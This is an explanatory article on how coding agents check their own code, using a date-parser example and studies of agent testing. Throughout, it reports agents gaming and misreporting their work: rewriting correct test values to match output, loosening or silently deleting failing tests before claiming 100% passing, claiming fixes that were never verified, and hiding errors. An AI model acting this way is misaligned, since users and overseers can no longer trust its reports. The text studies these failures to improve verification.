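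Some harnesses accept code that changed after its tests passed. In a run described earlier, GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after testing and submitted the new version untested. Hamdi and colleagues found 15 such cases, 14 of them in a set-up where a single agent both writes and submits the code. That set-up accepts a submission only if the most recent command returned a successful exit code, but it doesn't compare the submitted code with the code that ran. Hamdi and colleagues also tried a set-up in which a separate tester agent runs the saved tests on a candidate and decides whether to submit it. Gao's scoring rule ties checks to versions more directly, counting a completion as supported only if the latest pass of each required check was on the exact source the agent left behind, identified by a fingerprint of the files.

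A limit on how many times an agent can run its program can make late edits hard to test. In *PhysCodeGym* (2026), agents write programs that reconstruct a moving scene by simulating it, and they can launch these programs only a fixed number of times. On one task, Claude Code revised its program after using up its launches. The revised program passed the static checks, which read the code without running it, but it could not run and failed the checks on its output. On the same task, Codex noticed that its simulation was stalling, changed the settings, used its last launch to run the final program, and inspected the frames. An agent with limited launches does better to keep one in reserve, or to deliver the last version it managed to run.

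Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that only 6.2–13.6% of editing turns were followed by a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. An edit in the middle of a run doesn't need its own check if a later check covers it, and much of the shortfall may come from agents making several edits before one test. The figures therefore don't measure how many final edits went untested.

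### Inspecting the result without running it

Other checks inspect what the agent produced without running it. They are usually much more informative when they fail than when they pass. If `src/dates.py` does not compile, the work is certainly broken, but many broken parsers still compile.

**Confirming that a file exists.** Suppose the user also wants a file that lists every customer record with an invalid date. The agent runs the new parser over the records and then checks:

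```
test -f rejected.csv && echo "Report created"
```

With the half-right edit, the output file is missing a customer born on "29 February 1900", but the check passes because it only looks for the file. It would also pass on a file left over from a run before the edit. The agent could instead add a record with that date to a copy of the input and look for it in the output. Checking for the file is still a useful first step because it catches a script that wrote to the wrong folder or stopped before writing anything. Some graders that agents write for training tasks also check only that a file exists.

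Opening the output file is a better check but may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which MiniMax-M2.5 worked on a task about a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which. The agent inspected its output files and counted their rows, but missed that the task required the connections to point in a particular direction. When the researchers added a general instruction to verify the work, the agent went back to that requirement, corrected the file and passed.

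**Searching for a string.** After the tidy-up, the agent might run

```
grep -n "isleap" src/dates.py
```

and find the new condition on the expected line. The match shows only that the edit reached the file, and in this case the function fails on every February date. A search can also reject correct work. If the agent, or a grader, looks for `year % 400` as proof of the century rule, a correct parser that uses `calendar.isleap` has no match. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), which generates long command-line tasks together with their graders, forbids such checks for this reason. Its graders may not look for particular settings or commands. They have to use the finished system as a client would, for example by sending a query and examining the rows that come back. For the date parser, that means calling the function with 29 February 2024.

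A search is good supporting evidence when the request is about text, such as removing a retired web address. It is also the natural way to find other code that calls a function whose name or arguments the agent has changed.

**Importing or compiling.** Python can compile and import a module without running the functions in it:

```
python -m py_compile src/dates.py && python -c "import dates"
```

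Both commands succeed on the version without `import calendar` because Python looks up the name only when it runs the line that uses it. A linter such as pyflakes, which reads code for likely mistakes, would report the undefined name but not the half-right edit, which is valid Python that implements the wrong rule. Only a call with a suitable date exposes that error.

A build catches more mistakes in a language such as Rust or Go, whose compiler rejects undefined names and mismatched types, and more still if it includes code that uses the new functions as the specification describes them. Wang and colleagues found that 236 of 1,304 stages that failed their tests for new behaviour did so because the hidden tests would not compile. The agent's code caused 228 of these failures, 61.4% of them through interface mismatches such as missing names or wrong parameter types. The agent would have caught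 many of these mistakes by compiling a few lines that call its code by the names in the specification, even without running them.

A document can compile and still violate the task's requirements. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi-K2.7-Code had to fix a document by swapping words. It confirmed that the document compiled but overlooked that some of its substitutions were not allowed. A test can also import the real program without running the code that contains the bug. In one of Gao's cases, an agent's test script imported Django and created real query objects, but replaced the step that fetches data from the database with a stand-in. The bug concerned the order of results, which Django's SQL compiler determines, and the stand-in kept the compiler from running. The script passed on the original code, the agent's patch and the correct fix.

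**Seeing that a process is alive or a port is open.** Suppose the date parser sits behind a small web service:

```
pgrep -f date_service && nc -z localhost 8000 && echo "Service is up"
```

The first command finds a running process, and the second confirms that something accepts connections on port 8000. Neither sends a date. The service could return an error for every date in February, or the process could be the old one from before the edit. Restarting the service and requesting a single date covers both possibilities:

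```
curl "localhost:8000/parse?date=2024-02-29"
```

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that an agent caught by making a real request. The task was to write a script that waits until a PostgreSQL database is ready and then runs a given command. The agent's first version used its own small parser to read the database address. Before finishing, the agent tried an address that included a port number, and the database client returned an error that the database "db:5432" did not exist, because the parser had put the host and port where the database name belonged. The agent removed the parser, then tested both the waiting and the final command. Checks of the script's syntax or of whether port 5432 was open would have passed despite the bug.

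A port check is still the right first step when a request fails, because it distinguishes a service that is down from one that returns wrong responses. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.7-Max sensibly combined different levels of checking while configuring request logging on an nginx web server. The agent checked the configuration, requested pages from the server, then read the log to see whether the requests had been recorded, and it passed the task.

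### A flush from the wrong place

Two of Gao's cases are harder to classify, because in both the agent used the developers' own tests and the problem lay in how its edit interacted with them. The study covers only 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, which Gao chose because they were likely to show this kind of interaction. The attempts came from two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2 24B, which are much smaller and older than the strongest agents of late 2026. The cases show that these failures can happen, but the study doesn't estimate how often. Gao analysed many of the cases after seeing the results, and the full experimental records are not yet public.

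The first case is the Django repair from the previous section. Qwen's patch flushed the output on every write and left `flush()` itself doing nothing, but still passed the developers' test. Gao traced the flushes during the unchanged test on Qwen's patch and found two, which came from the writes before and after the explicit `flush()` call, not from the call itself. Qwen claimed a fix in both of the runs that produced this patch. Devstral, also in two runs, wrote a `flush()` that forwards the call whenever the underlying output supports it.

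| Version | Developers' test | `flush()` reaches the output | Writing to an output that has no `flush()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | fails | no | works |
| Developers' fix | passes | yes | works |
| Qwen's patch | passes | no | stops with an error |
| Devstral's patches | passes | yes | works |

Running the test on the old code first would not have helped. The test fails on the original code and passes on the developers' fix, but it also passes on Qwen's and Devstral's patches. Failing on the old code and passing on the new shows only that a test detects some difference between them. In this case the difference was a flush inside `write` that nobody had asked for.

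Users who only want a progress message to appear before a slow step may never notice that `flush()` does nothing, because every write now flushes anyway. The fault in the last column is harder to excuse, because Django's wrapper used to accept output objects that can write but not flush, and Qwen's patch makes it crash on them. The agent could have found the `flush()` fault by counting flushes immediately before and after the explicit call, and the crash by writing to an object without a `flush()` method.

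In a follow-up, Gao also found a weakness in the developers' test that was unrelated to Qwen. Gao expected the correct fixes to cause one flush during the test but recorded two. The second probably came from Python's clean-up. Python closes an output object when discarding it, and closing the object flushes it. When Gao changed the test to write directly to the underlying output and never call `flush()`, the correct fix still passed. It failed only when Gao kept a reference to the wrapper, which stopped Python from discarding it. So the test can pass on a correct fix without making the call it was written to check.

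The date parser could have the same problem. Suppose a test asserts that 29 February 1900 is invalid and treats any error as a rejection. The version without `import calendar` raises an error because the name `calendar` is undefined, so the test passes. The test would catch the missing import if it accepted only `ValueError`, which the parser raises for invalid dates.

### A test runner that cannot start

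In the second case, also a Django issue, the agent's edit prevented the tests from running at all. In a Devstral run, the agent changed `call_command`, the function Django uses to run its management commands, and the new code used a name that the agent had not imported. Django's test runner calls `call_command` during startup, so it stopped with an error before reaching either of the two groups of tests that the agent had to run. Both results came back as unknown, but the agent still ended by claiming that the issue was fixed.

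The agent falsely claimed success after running a command that never reached the behaviour in question. No test passed, so this is not strictly a perfunctory check. Three Qwen runs on the same issue also broke the start-up, but in those the agent did not claim a fix. Gao counts the four runs as candidates on one issue, one of them with an unsupported claim.

To test whether the patches would otherwise have worked, Gao restored the original `call_command` during start-up only, then switched back to each agent's version before the tests began. Both groups of tests then ran for all four patches, and all of them failed. The edits had broken the runner without solving the issue. Gao cautions that a pass with a repaired runner can't replace an ordinary pass. In a constructed example, a program with a fault that affected only start-up passed under the substitution, even though it could not start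 normally.

The same mechanism appears in a Qwen run on pytest, but without the false claim. The issue concerned the mode that one kind of file object reports. The agent also edited a neighbouring function and deleted the line that returned its result. Pytest uses that function when it starts, so none of the four selected tests could run. When Gao restored only the deleted line, the three tests of existing behaviour passed, but the test for the reported bug failed. Restoring only the other part of the edit left pytest unable to start.

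A runner that crashes on start-up gives an obvious error, but an agent can easily blame it on the environment. The agent can check this by setting its edit aside and running any one test. If the runner then starts, the edit caused the crash. But the error is not always visible. Gao also examined a script from Superpowers, a collection of ready-made procedures for coding agents, that runs a project's tests one at a time through npm, the JavaScript package manager. On a machine without npm, the script could finish with the message "all tests clean" without running any tests.

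## Tests that repeat the code's own mistake

Suppose the agent with the half-right date parser does think of century years. It believes that every year divisible by four is a leap year, so it writes this test:

```python
assert parse_date("1900-02-29") == (1900, 2, 29)
```

The test passes only because of the bug, since 1900 had no 29 February. It does call the edited function on a date the function handles incorrectly, and it compares the whole result with a specific expected value. It also fails on the original parser and passes on the edited one, so running it on the old code first would only make the agent more confident.

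Passing a test is weak evidence that code is right if the same misunderstanding produced both the code and the expected answer. Suppose an agent misreads a rule in 40% of tasks and makes no other mistakes. If it writes the test from the same reading, the code always passes, and the chance that it is right stays at 60%. Suppose instead that someone else writes the test from the task description, misreads it just as often, and makes the same mistake as the agent would in half of those cases. Right code then passes 60% of the time and wrong code passes 20% of the time, so a pass raises the chance that the code is right to about 82%. The tester reads no better than the agent and rejects 40% of correct code, but a pass is still stronger evidence because the tester's mistakes are partly different from the agent's.

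### Expected answers copied from the code

The quickest way to get a test's expected answer is to run the program and paste in the output, but after a bug fix this only records what the new code does, whether or not it is correct. A model can make the same mistake by reading the code and working out what it would return.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests that a model writes from faulty code repeat the code's mistake. They took 145 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults in or near the changed functions. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some test could detect. They then gave a language model the code before the change, the faulty code after it and the difference between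 them, and had it write a test for the changed lines. The model had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed.

Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both.

The procedure favours tests that agree with the code, because the model keeps revising until the test passes. Charoosaei and colleagues copied that rule from existing test-writing tools to study the risk it creates. An agent fixing a reported bug may do better because it also has the report to work from. In the study, 83–91% of the tests that protected a fault still passed only on the faulty code after several later changes to the projects. When somebody repairs such a fault, the test fails, which makes the repair look like the mistake.

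### One misreading in both code and test

An agent can also calculate the expected answer separately and still get the same wrong answer as its code. Hamdi and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, had to compute the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms. It misread one of the material parameters and made the same mistake in both its program and the expected results of its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

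Suppose a metal bar starts to yield at a stress of 200 MPa and a strain of 0.1%, and the task gives a hardening value of 20,000 MPa. That value could be the slope of stress against total strain or against permanent strain only. At a strain of 0.2%, the stress is 220 MPa if the slope uses total strain and about 218.2 MPa if it uses permanent strain. If the task means permanent strain but the agent assumes total strain, its program and its hand calculation will both give 220 MPa, which is a plausible value. To notice the error, the agent would need a value that doesn't depend on its own reading of the task, such as one from a published worked example.

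The same thing can happen with a whole program. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a version of make, a tool that builds software from source files, without being able to inspect or run the original. All the agents' tests passed, but at first their version could build little beyond a simple C program. Building real software exposed several missing features, and adding them took about another week. The agents had based the tests and the program on the same specification, so a feature they overlooked in it was likely to be missing from both.

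### Inputs on which the mistake has no effect

A test with a correct expected answer can still miss a fault if the input is too easy. Hamdi and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to simulate vibrations in a solid body divided into small blocks. It tested the program only on a cube with sides of length one, lined up with the axes. The tests passed, but the program failed on a mesh of distorted blocks.

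These programs calculate on a standard block and use a matrix to convert the results to each real block. A cube is a poor test because, when it is aligned, this matrix is the same at every point and has zeros off the diagonal, so the common mistake of swapping its rows and columns changes nothing. GLM-5.2, another model, also failed on the distorted mesh. It had confirmed general properties, such as the symmetry of one matrix, and treated them as evidence that the whole calculation was right, but a wrong formula can have all of these properties too.

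Other easy inputs give the function nothing to do. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, asked for tests of a function that applies rules to incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document manager. To see whether the tests could detect a fault, the evaluators replaced the function's body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4's test used a mailbox with two messages, both already seen, and asserted that the function returned 0, made no calls to the mail server and left both messages there. All three assertions are also true of a function that does nothing. The reference tests used rules that delete messages, move them or mark them as read, so a function that did nothing would fail.

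Developers write tests with this weakness too. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, studied the developers' tests in eleven open-source Java projects. Every yes-or-no decision in a program has two outcomes, and the tests reached 32,944 of the 51,382 outcomes. For each outcome reached, a tool forced the decision the other way and reran the tests that had reached it. In 5,999 cases (18.2%) the program took a different path and no test failed. Of the methods in which the tests reached every outcome, a third had at least one such case.

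One of their examples is a method that returns true if two intervals touch without overlapping. The original test tries 0–10 with 10–20, which touch, and 0–10 with 5–20, which overlap. It passes even if the method mistakenly checks whether one interval ends at or before the start of the other, instead of exactly at the start. A third pair, 0–10 and 15–20, exposes the mistake, because the faulty method reports that these intervals touch. The third pair runs no new code, so a coverage report, which measures how much of a program the tests run, would show no improvement.

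Rahman and colleagues also looked closely at 22 of the undetected cases:

| Why no test failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The result was the same for the inputs used, so a different input was necessary | 11 |
| The forced decision changed the program's state but not the relevant result | 8 |
| The difference was visible, but no test looked at it | 2 |
| An effect of the measuring tool | 1 |

They chose two cases from each project, so the proportions don't describe all 5,999. Still, stricter assertions would have caught only two of the 22. Agents' assertions may also not be much weaker than people's. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared the two and did not find a large gap, though a clear one was expected. Telling an agent to write stronger assertions may therefore help less than telling it to choose harder inputs.

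An agent can check whether its test inputs are too easy by breaking the code on purpose, for example by changing a `<` to a `>`, and seeing whether any test fails. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this especially when one agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges the results. The method can only break code that exists, so it won't reveal that the half-right date parser lacks a century rule. It also won't expose the test that wrongly expects 29 February 1900 to be valid, because that test fails, as the method requires, when the agent removes the leap-year condition.

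### Confirmatory self-testing

In confirmatory self-testing, an agent's verifier contains an unjustified check, and the agent tests the verifier only on solutions that pass that check. *VerifierBench* (October 2026) illustrates this with a task based on a Django bug, for which GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that was supposed to accept any correct fix and reject the rest.

The verifier protected too many of the project's files from change, including some named `__init__.py`, although the task contained no such restriction. In many Python projects these files hold only a few lines of set-up, but Django keeps the code for its database fields in one of them, and a correct fix may edit it. To test the verifier, the agent wrote a correct patch to a different file, `query.py`. It repaired the patch's formatting and the way the environment reset between runs until the verifier accepted the good patch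 and rejected the bad ones, but none of its test patches edited an `__init__.py` file.

The table shows what a verifier would do with four patches, with and without the unjustified rule:

| Test patch | Verifier without the rule | Verifier with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, edits `query.py` | accepts | accepts |
| Broken, edits `query.py` | rejects | rejects |
| Broken, edits `__init__.py` | rejects | rejects |
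| Correct, edits `__init__.py` | accepts | rejects |

Only the last row reveals the fault, so adding more patches like the other three would not have exposed it. The verifier correctly rejects the broken patch to `__init__.py`, but the verdict doesn't show whether it did so because the patch was broken or because it touched the wrong file.

*VerifierBench* contains similar cases. Two verifiers for a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, didn't allow changes to a folder that a valid fix could edit, and each rejected all four correct solutions in the benchmark. A verifier written by Qwen3.7 Plus treated a missing optional argument as empty instead of using its documented default, and every correct solution that the agent tested happened to supply the argument. The researchers picked these cases to explain failures they already knew about, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is.

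These verifiers rejected good work, whereas the date parser accepts a bad date, but the tests fail in the same way. If an agent believes that every fourth year is a leap year and tests 2024, 2028 and 2032, all three tests will pass, as they would if the code used the correct rule. The agent needs to test a year for which another plausible rule gives a different answer. Listing the possible rules before choosing the dates would help, though an agent that doesn't know the century rule may not list it.

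### Replacing the component at issue with a stand-in

Tests often replace part of a program with a mock, a stand-in object that returns prepared answers. This makes sense for a payment service or a slow database, because the test then runs quickly and gives the same result every time. It defeats the purpose if the mock replaces the part that the agent has just changed:

```python
def test_leap_day_booking():
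    with patch("booking.parse_date", return_value=(2024, 2, 29)):
        assert booking.create("2024-02-29").day == 29
```

This test passes with any version of the date parser, since the parser never runs. Gao's Django script, which replaced the database step, failed as a check for the same reason. The agent also wrote its assumption about the parser's output into the test, so the test checks only how the booking code handles that output.

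A mock can also contain a wrong assumption about something the agent did not change. Suppose a program reads dates from a customer database that sends them as "29/02/2024", but the agent assumes the year comes first. Its mock returns "2024-02-29", and the parser handles this correctly. The test passes, but the program will fail on the first real record.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, measured how much agents use mocks in real projects by analysing more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025. The commits came from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that contained configuration files for Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. They attributed a commit to an agent if it listed a coding agent as author or co-author. They counted a commit that changed tests as adding mocks if it introduced a name containing a word such as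 "mock", "stub" or "fake". They read 100 of the commits that this second rule had identified and agreed with the classification of 94.

Agents added mocks in 36% of their 11,035 commits that touched tests, compared with 26% of the 158,326 other commits that touched tests. Some of this gap could come from agents working on projects that already use more mocks, so Hora and Robbes also compared commits within the same project. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for others, a difference they class as small. In the 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference they class as negligible.

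These figures show that agents use mocks somewhat more than people do, at least where agents do a lot of the work. They don't show that the extra mocks do harm, because the study didn't examine what each mock replaced. Sometimes developers ask for mocks. Home Assistant, a home-automation project, instructs agents to mock external services. Browser Use, a project for controlling web browsers, forbids mocks except for the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which didn't seem to fall under the exception.

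### Changing the test until the code passes

When a test fails, the code or the test may be wrong, and the agent has to decide which to change. In another run that Hamdi and colleagues describe, Kimi K3 was working on a different model of hardening, in which stretching a metal makes it yield sooner under compression. One of its tests had the correct expected stress, which did not match the program's output. Kimi K3 left the program unchanged and replaced that value with a calculation that reproduced the output. The tests then passed, but the program failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

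An agent can also keep the test and make it less strict. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes agents that write and repair tests for a web application. On its fourth attempt to repair one test, the agent changed the assertion `toBe(5)`, which requires the value 5, to `toBeTruthy()`, which accepts almost anything except zero or an empty value. In another group of tests, it failed several times to repair one case, then removed the case without mentioning it and reported that 100% of the tests passed.

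These rewrites happened during the agents' runs and may not appear in a project's history. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 accepted pull requests in 391 Java projects, 18,375 of them with traces of a coding agent. For changes of similar size in the same project, the odds that a pull request modified existing tests were 0.70–0.76 times as high when an agent had taken part, and the odds that it deleted tests were 0.51–0.77 times as high. Agents mostly added new tests. This is fairly good evidence that agents do not routinely rewrite developers' tests in accepted work. It can't rule out what Kimi K3 did, because a pull request contains only the final version of a test, and reviewers may have rejected the worst cases.

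*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes tests and code together. In fewer than 10% of its failed cases, the agent broke correct code to satisfy a wrong test or dropped a valid test to suit wrong code. Far more often, the code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's. The agent's tests and code had become consistent with each other, but both missed something the task required. Tests that already agree with wrong code may therefore be a bigger problem than tests the agent alters to fit it.

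### Whether a misunderstanding makes a check perfunctory

Calling some of these tests perfunctory may seem unfair. Kimi K3 worked out expected results for the hardening metal, and its only mistake was to misread a parameter, which is an error in the physics rather than careless checking. Telling such an agent to check more thoroughly would only produce more tests with the same misreading.

The objection is right about the cause, but the definition doesn't consider the cause, and those tests could not have revealed the misreading. They could have caught other faults, such as a wrong sign or a missing step, so they were a substantive check on the coding but a perfunctory one on the agent's understanding of the task. Which check matters more depends on the task. Sorting a list is easy to understand and fairly easy to get wrong in code, so tests based on the agent's own understanding are useful.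 In finite element work, misunderstandings are often the more dangerous mistakes.

Some evidence also suggests that a better procedure can prevent part of the problem without a better-informed model. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models written requirements for ten known bugs in a Java library, without the source code. Their expected results were closer to the requirements than to what the program did. The experiment was small, the models are old, and the results varied a lot between bugs and models. Still, it suggests that a model can sometimes work out the right answer when it hasn't seen the wrong one. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) relies on this when preparing its tests. It keeps the inputs from a generated test, discards the expected answer and has a model write a new one from the task description. An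 agent could similarly write its expected answers before its code, and some researchers give the testing to a separate agent.

Neither step would have helped if Kimi K3 had misread the parameter every time it read the task. The other Kimi K3 run is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding, because the test already contained the correct stress. Tests are often wrong, and Kimi K3 may have sincerely concluded that this one was. But matching the test to the program's output could not show which of the two was right, while going back to the formula in the task could have.

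## Checks that hide a failure, and failures that are explained away

The four-date script from the first example, saved as `check_leap.py`, correctly fails on the half-right date parser, with the message "1900-02-29 was accepted" and exit code 1. An agent can run this script and still conclude that the parser works. The failure may not reach the agent, or the agent may see it and dismiss it as harmless.

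An agent can learn that a command failed from its ordinary output, its error output (a separate stream for warnings and crash messages) or its exit code. The shell tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) returns all three and marks any non-zero exit code as an error, "so the model sees the failure clearly", but a few characters of code can suppress any of them.

### How a failure gets lost

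**A success message that always prints.** Suppose the agent writes a longer script that compares each date with the right answer:

```python
for text, valid in [("2024-02-29", True), ("1900-02-29", False)]:
    try:
        parse_date(text)
        good = valid
    except ValueError:
        good = not valid
    print("ok" if good else "MISMATCH", text)
print("All leap-year checks passed")
```

On the half-right parser, the output is:

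```
ok 2024-02-29
MISMATCH 1900-02-29
All leap-year checks passed
```

The script tests the right date against the right answer and finds the fault, but the last line it prints is false and its exit code is 0. Anyone who reads all three lines of output will notice the mismatch, but with sixty dates, or with output cut to the last few lines, the agent may see only the final one. The script should count the mismatches and end with `sys.exit(1)` if there are any. The same message would be harmless after a series of assertions, because a failed assertion stops the script before it prints the message.

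**An exception caught and ignored.** The agent might also run the parser over a sample of real records:

```python
for line in open("sample_dates.txt"):
    try:
        parse_date(line.strip())
    except Exception:
        pass
print("Processed the whole sample")
```

The version of the parser without `import calendar` raises an error on every February date. The loop ignores these errors and the script ends with exit code 0. The closing message is true despite the errors. The agent may have had a good reason for the `try`, since real records contain invalid dates and the parser is supposed to reject them. Catching only `ValueError` would have kept that behaviour and let the error from the missing import stop the script. Counting the rejected dates would also help, because a parser that rejects every February date in a sample of birthdays is clearly broken.

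Agents also hide failures in the software they deliver, which makes it harder to check. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and documented every failure in tests up to November 2025. It found that agents repeatedly suppressed errors so that an application would run. In a journal app, one button was supposed to summarize the user's entry. The agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key for the outside service, so the call failed and the user saw a stock sentence that began "Today was a good day". A test that clicks the button and checks only that some text appears would pass. To catch the failure, the test would have to look for something that only a real summary could contain, such as a name from the entry. The lab gives no rates, and the tools it used are about a year old.

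**Error output discarded.** An agent can run the good script in a way that throws its message away:

```
python check_leap.py 2>/dev/null
```

The `2>/dev/null` at the end of the command discards error output. The script prints nothing when all four dates come out right, and now it prints nothing on the half-right parser either, because Python writes "1900-02-29 was accepted" to the error output. Only the exit code still differs between the two cases. People use `2>/dev/null` to silence harmless warnings, and agents have a further reason to use it because every line of output takes up room in the prompt, but in a check the error output is usually the part worth reading.

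This happened often in the experiment where an instruction file gave an outdated path for a project's tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues report that Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, hid the resulting error with `2>/dev/null` in 16 of its 38 runs. The shell setting `pipefail` preserves a failure when an agent pipes output through `tail`, but it doesn't help when the agent discards the error message. The researchers suggest that a harness could prevent the problem by flagging nonexistent paths in an instruction file before the agent runs anything, but they didn't evaluate this. The finished code doesn't show that any of this happened. On four of the tasks with the outdated command, all 15 of the runs by Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced the same patch, byte for byte.

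**An exit code lost or overridden.** Two common endings remove the last sign of failure:

```
python check_leap.py 2>/dev/null || true
python check_leap.py 2>/dev/null; echo "Check finished"
```

In the first line, `|| true` replaces any failing code with 0. In the second, the shell returns the code of the last command, and `echo` practically always succeeds. The agent now gets the same result from the half-right parser as from the correct one, so a substantive script has become a perfunctory check, though the script itself hasn't changed. Either line would pass a harness that accepts work only after a command with exit code 0. Using `|| true` is fine when a failure doesn't matter, such as when deleting a temporary file that may not exist.

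**Output filtered to the lines that look good.** Suppose the project now has seven tests for dates, and the half-right edit fails the one for 1900:

```
pytest tests/test_dates.py | grep -o "[0-9]* passed"
```

Pytest ends with "1 failed, 6 passed", and the filter leaves "6 passed". The exit code is now that of `grep`, which is 0 because it found a match. Agents have to shorten output somehow, since a large test suite can produce thousands of lines. Keeping the last few lines usually preserves the summary, but a filter on particular words settles in advance what the agent can find out. Filtering for bad news has its own weakness. A search for "FAILED" prints nothing when every test passes and also when pytest crashes before running any. It is safer to save everything and print the exit code along with the end of the file:

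```
pytest tests/test_dates.py > test.log 2>&1; echo "exit code $?"; tail -n 5 test.log
```

Filtering also makes it harder for researchers to tell whether a check failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of ten models, infers from the recorded output whether an agent's last check passed, and treats one of its counts as a lower bound partly because agents often print only summary lines. In a separate count covering every submitted request, 59% of the misses followed a clean local run (47–77% across models). A run could look clean because filtering hid a failure or because the agent tested an easy date, and this count doesn't distinguish the two.

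**A tolerance wider than the expected value.** Numerical programs rarely produce exactly the expected number, so their tests allow for some error. Suppose a loaded beam should bend by 0.4 millimetres and the program works in metres:

```python
deflection = solve_beam()
assert abs(deflection - 0.0004) < 0.001
```

The test allows an error of 1 mm, but the expected deflection is 0.4 mm. A program that returns zero is off by 0.4 mm and passes. A program that returns 0.4 mm in the wrong direction is off by 0.8 mm and also passes, as does one that returns three times the expected value. If e is the expected value and t is the permitted error, zero passes whenever t > |e|, and an answer of the right size with the wrong sign passes whenever t > 2|e|. Setting the permitted error as a fraction of e avoids this. At 1%, the test accepts only answers between 0.396 and 0.404 mm. This doesn't work when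 e is zero, so the agent then has to choose an absolute limit that is small compared with the other quantities in the problem.

In the GPT-5.6 Luna run, the tests were so loose that a program reporting no movement would have passed them. The submitted program passed these tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. Hamdi and colleagues found assertions too loose to detect meaningful errors in 11 of their 249 wrong submissions (4.4%), so this was one of the rarer faults, at least in their tasks.

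### Printing a value instead of asserting it

Many agent scripts have neither an assertion nor a false success message. They print a value and leave the judgement to the model:

```python
print(parse_date("1900-02-29"))
```

The half-right parser prints `(1900, 2, 29)` and the script exits with code 0. The correct parser raises an error, so the script exits with code 1. The wrong parser therefore looks better if judged by exit code. An agent that knows the century rule will get the right answer if it reads the output rather than just glancing at it.

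Chen and colleagues measured how often agents print values and how often they assert them. They used public recordings of six models from late 2025, each working on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have screened for quality. Every run used mini-SWE-agent, whose prompt recommended testing edge cases but otherwise let the model decide whether, when and how to test. The researchers took the last version of each Python file with a test-like name that an agent wrote, and counted the print and assert statements by parsing the code. They counted a print only if it showed a value computed at run time. They left GPT-5.2 out of this count because it wrote such files in only 12 of its 500 tasks.

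| Model | Prints that reveal a value | Assertions | Prints per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8,462 | 2,159 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,382 | 466 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9,758 | 1,527 | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 16,885 | 3,115 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 7,709 | 1,529 | 5.0 |
| All five | 44,196 | 8,796 | 5.0 |

About 74% of the prints showed a result, an intermediate value or a field of an object. Another 21% showed an error or whether an operation had succeeded, and the remaining 5% gave a size or a count. Of the assertions, 57% required an exact value, while about 18% checked only that something existed, was true or had the right type. Many wrong fixes would also pass those weaker checks.

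The study's count of 44,196 excludes prints that consist only of fixed text, such as `print("Date parsing works")` from the first example, so it can't show how common these empty success messages are. It also excludes scripts with other names, such as `check_leap.py`, and commands that the agent types straight into the shell. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026 models, so the five-to-one ratio may not hold for current agents.

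Printed checks are arguably perfunctory, because a print gives the same exit code whether the value is right or wrong, and the model has to notice the error itself. In the earlier example, a pass from the strong script raised the chance that a fix is right from 60% to about 88%. If the agent printed the same values instead of asserting them, and noticed a wrong one only 60% of the time, it would catch 48% of the wrong fixes rather than 80%, and a pass would raise the chance only to about 73%. An agent that never read the output properly would learn almost nothing from it. Printing also lets the agent decide what it expected after it has seen the answer, when a plausible wrong value can easily seem right. An assertion also rechecks the value every time the agent reruns the file after an edit, while a printed value has to be read again each time.

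*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes instructions that tell agents to use assertions instead of printing values and inspecting them by eye. The instructions also require a script's output to distinguish "bug present" from "bug fixed".

However, a model can also check printed output by reading it. When it sees `(1900, 2, 29)` and recalls that 1900 wasn't a leap year, it makes the same comparison an assertion would have made, possibly with better judgement. Prints are also a natural way to find out what a program does before anyone knows what is wrong with it. Some of the 44,196 prints surely served that purpose, since the agents that wrote test files wrote the first one about 40% of the way through a run, on average. An assertion doesn't guarantee a good expected value either. Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress when it didn't match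 its program's result.

Chen and colleagues also found mixed evidence on whether tests with more assertions go with better results. All five models printed more on the tasks they failed than on those they solved, and three of the five also asserted slightly more on the failed tasks, but hard tasks probably lead to more of both. In runs that wrote test files, 19.8% of test executions on solved tasks and 21.3% on unsolved ones ended with a non-zero exit code, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Many of those failures may have come from tests that the agent ran before fixing the bug, when they should fail. When the researchers asked four models to write more or fewer test files, the number of solved tasks didn't change significantly.

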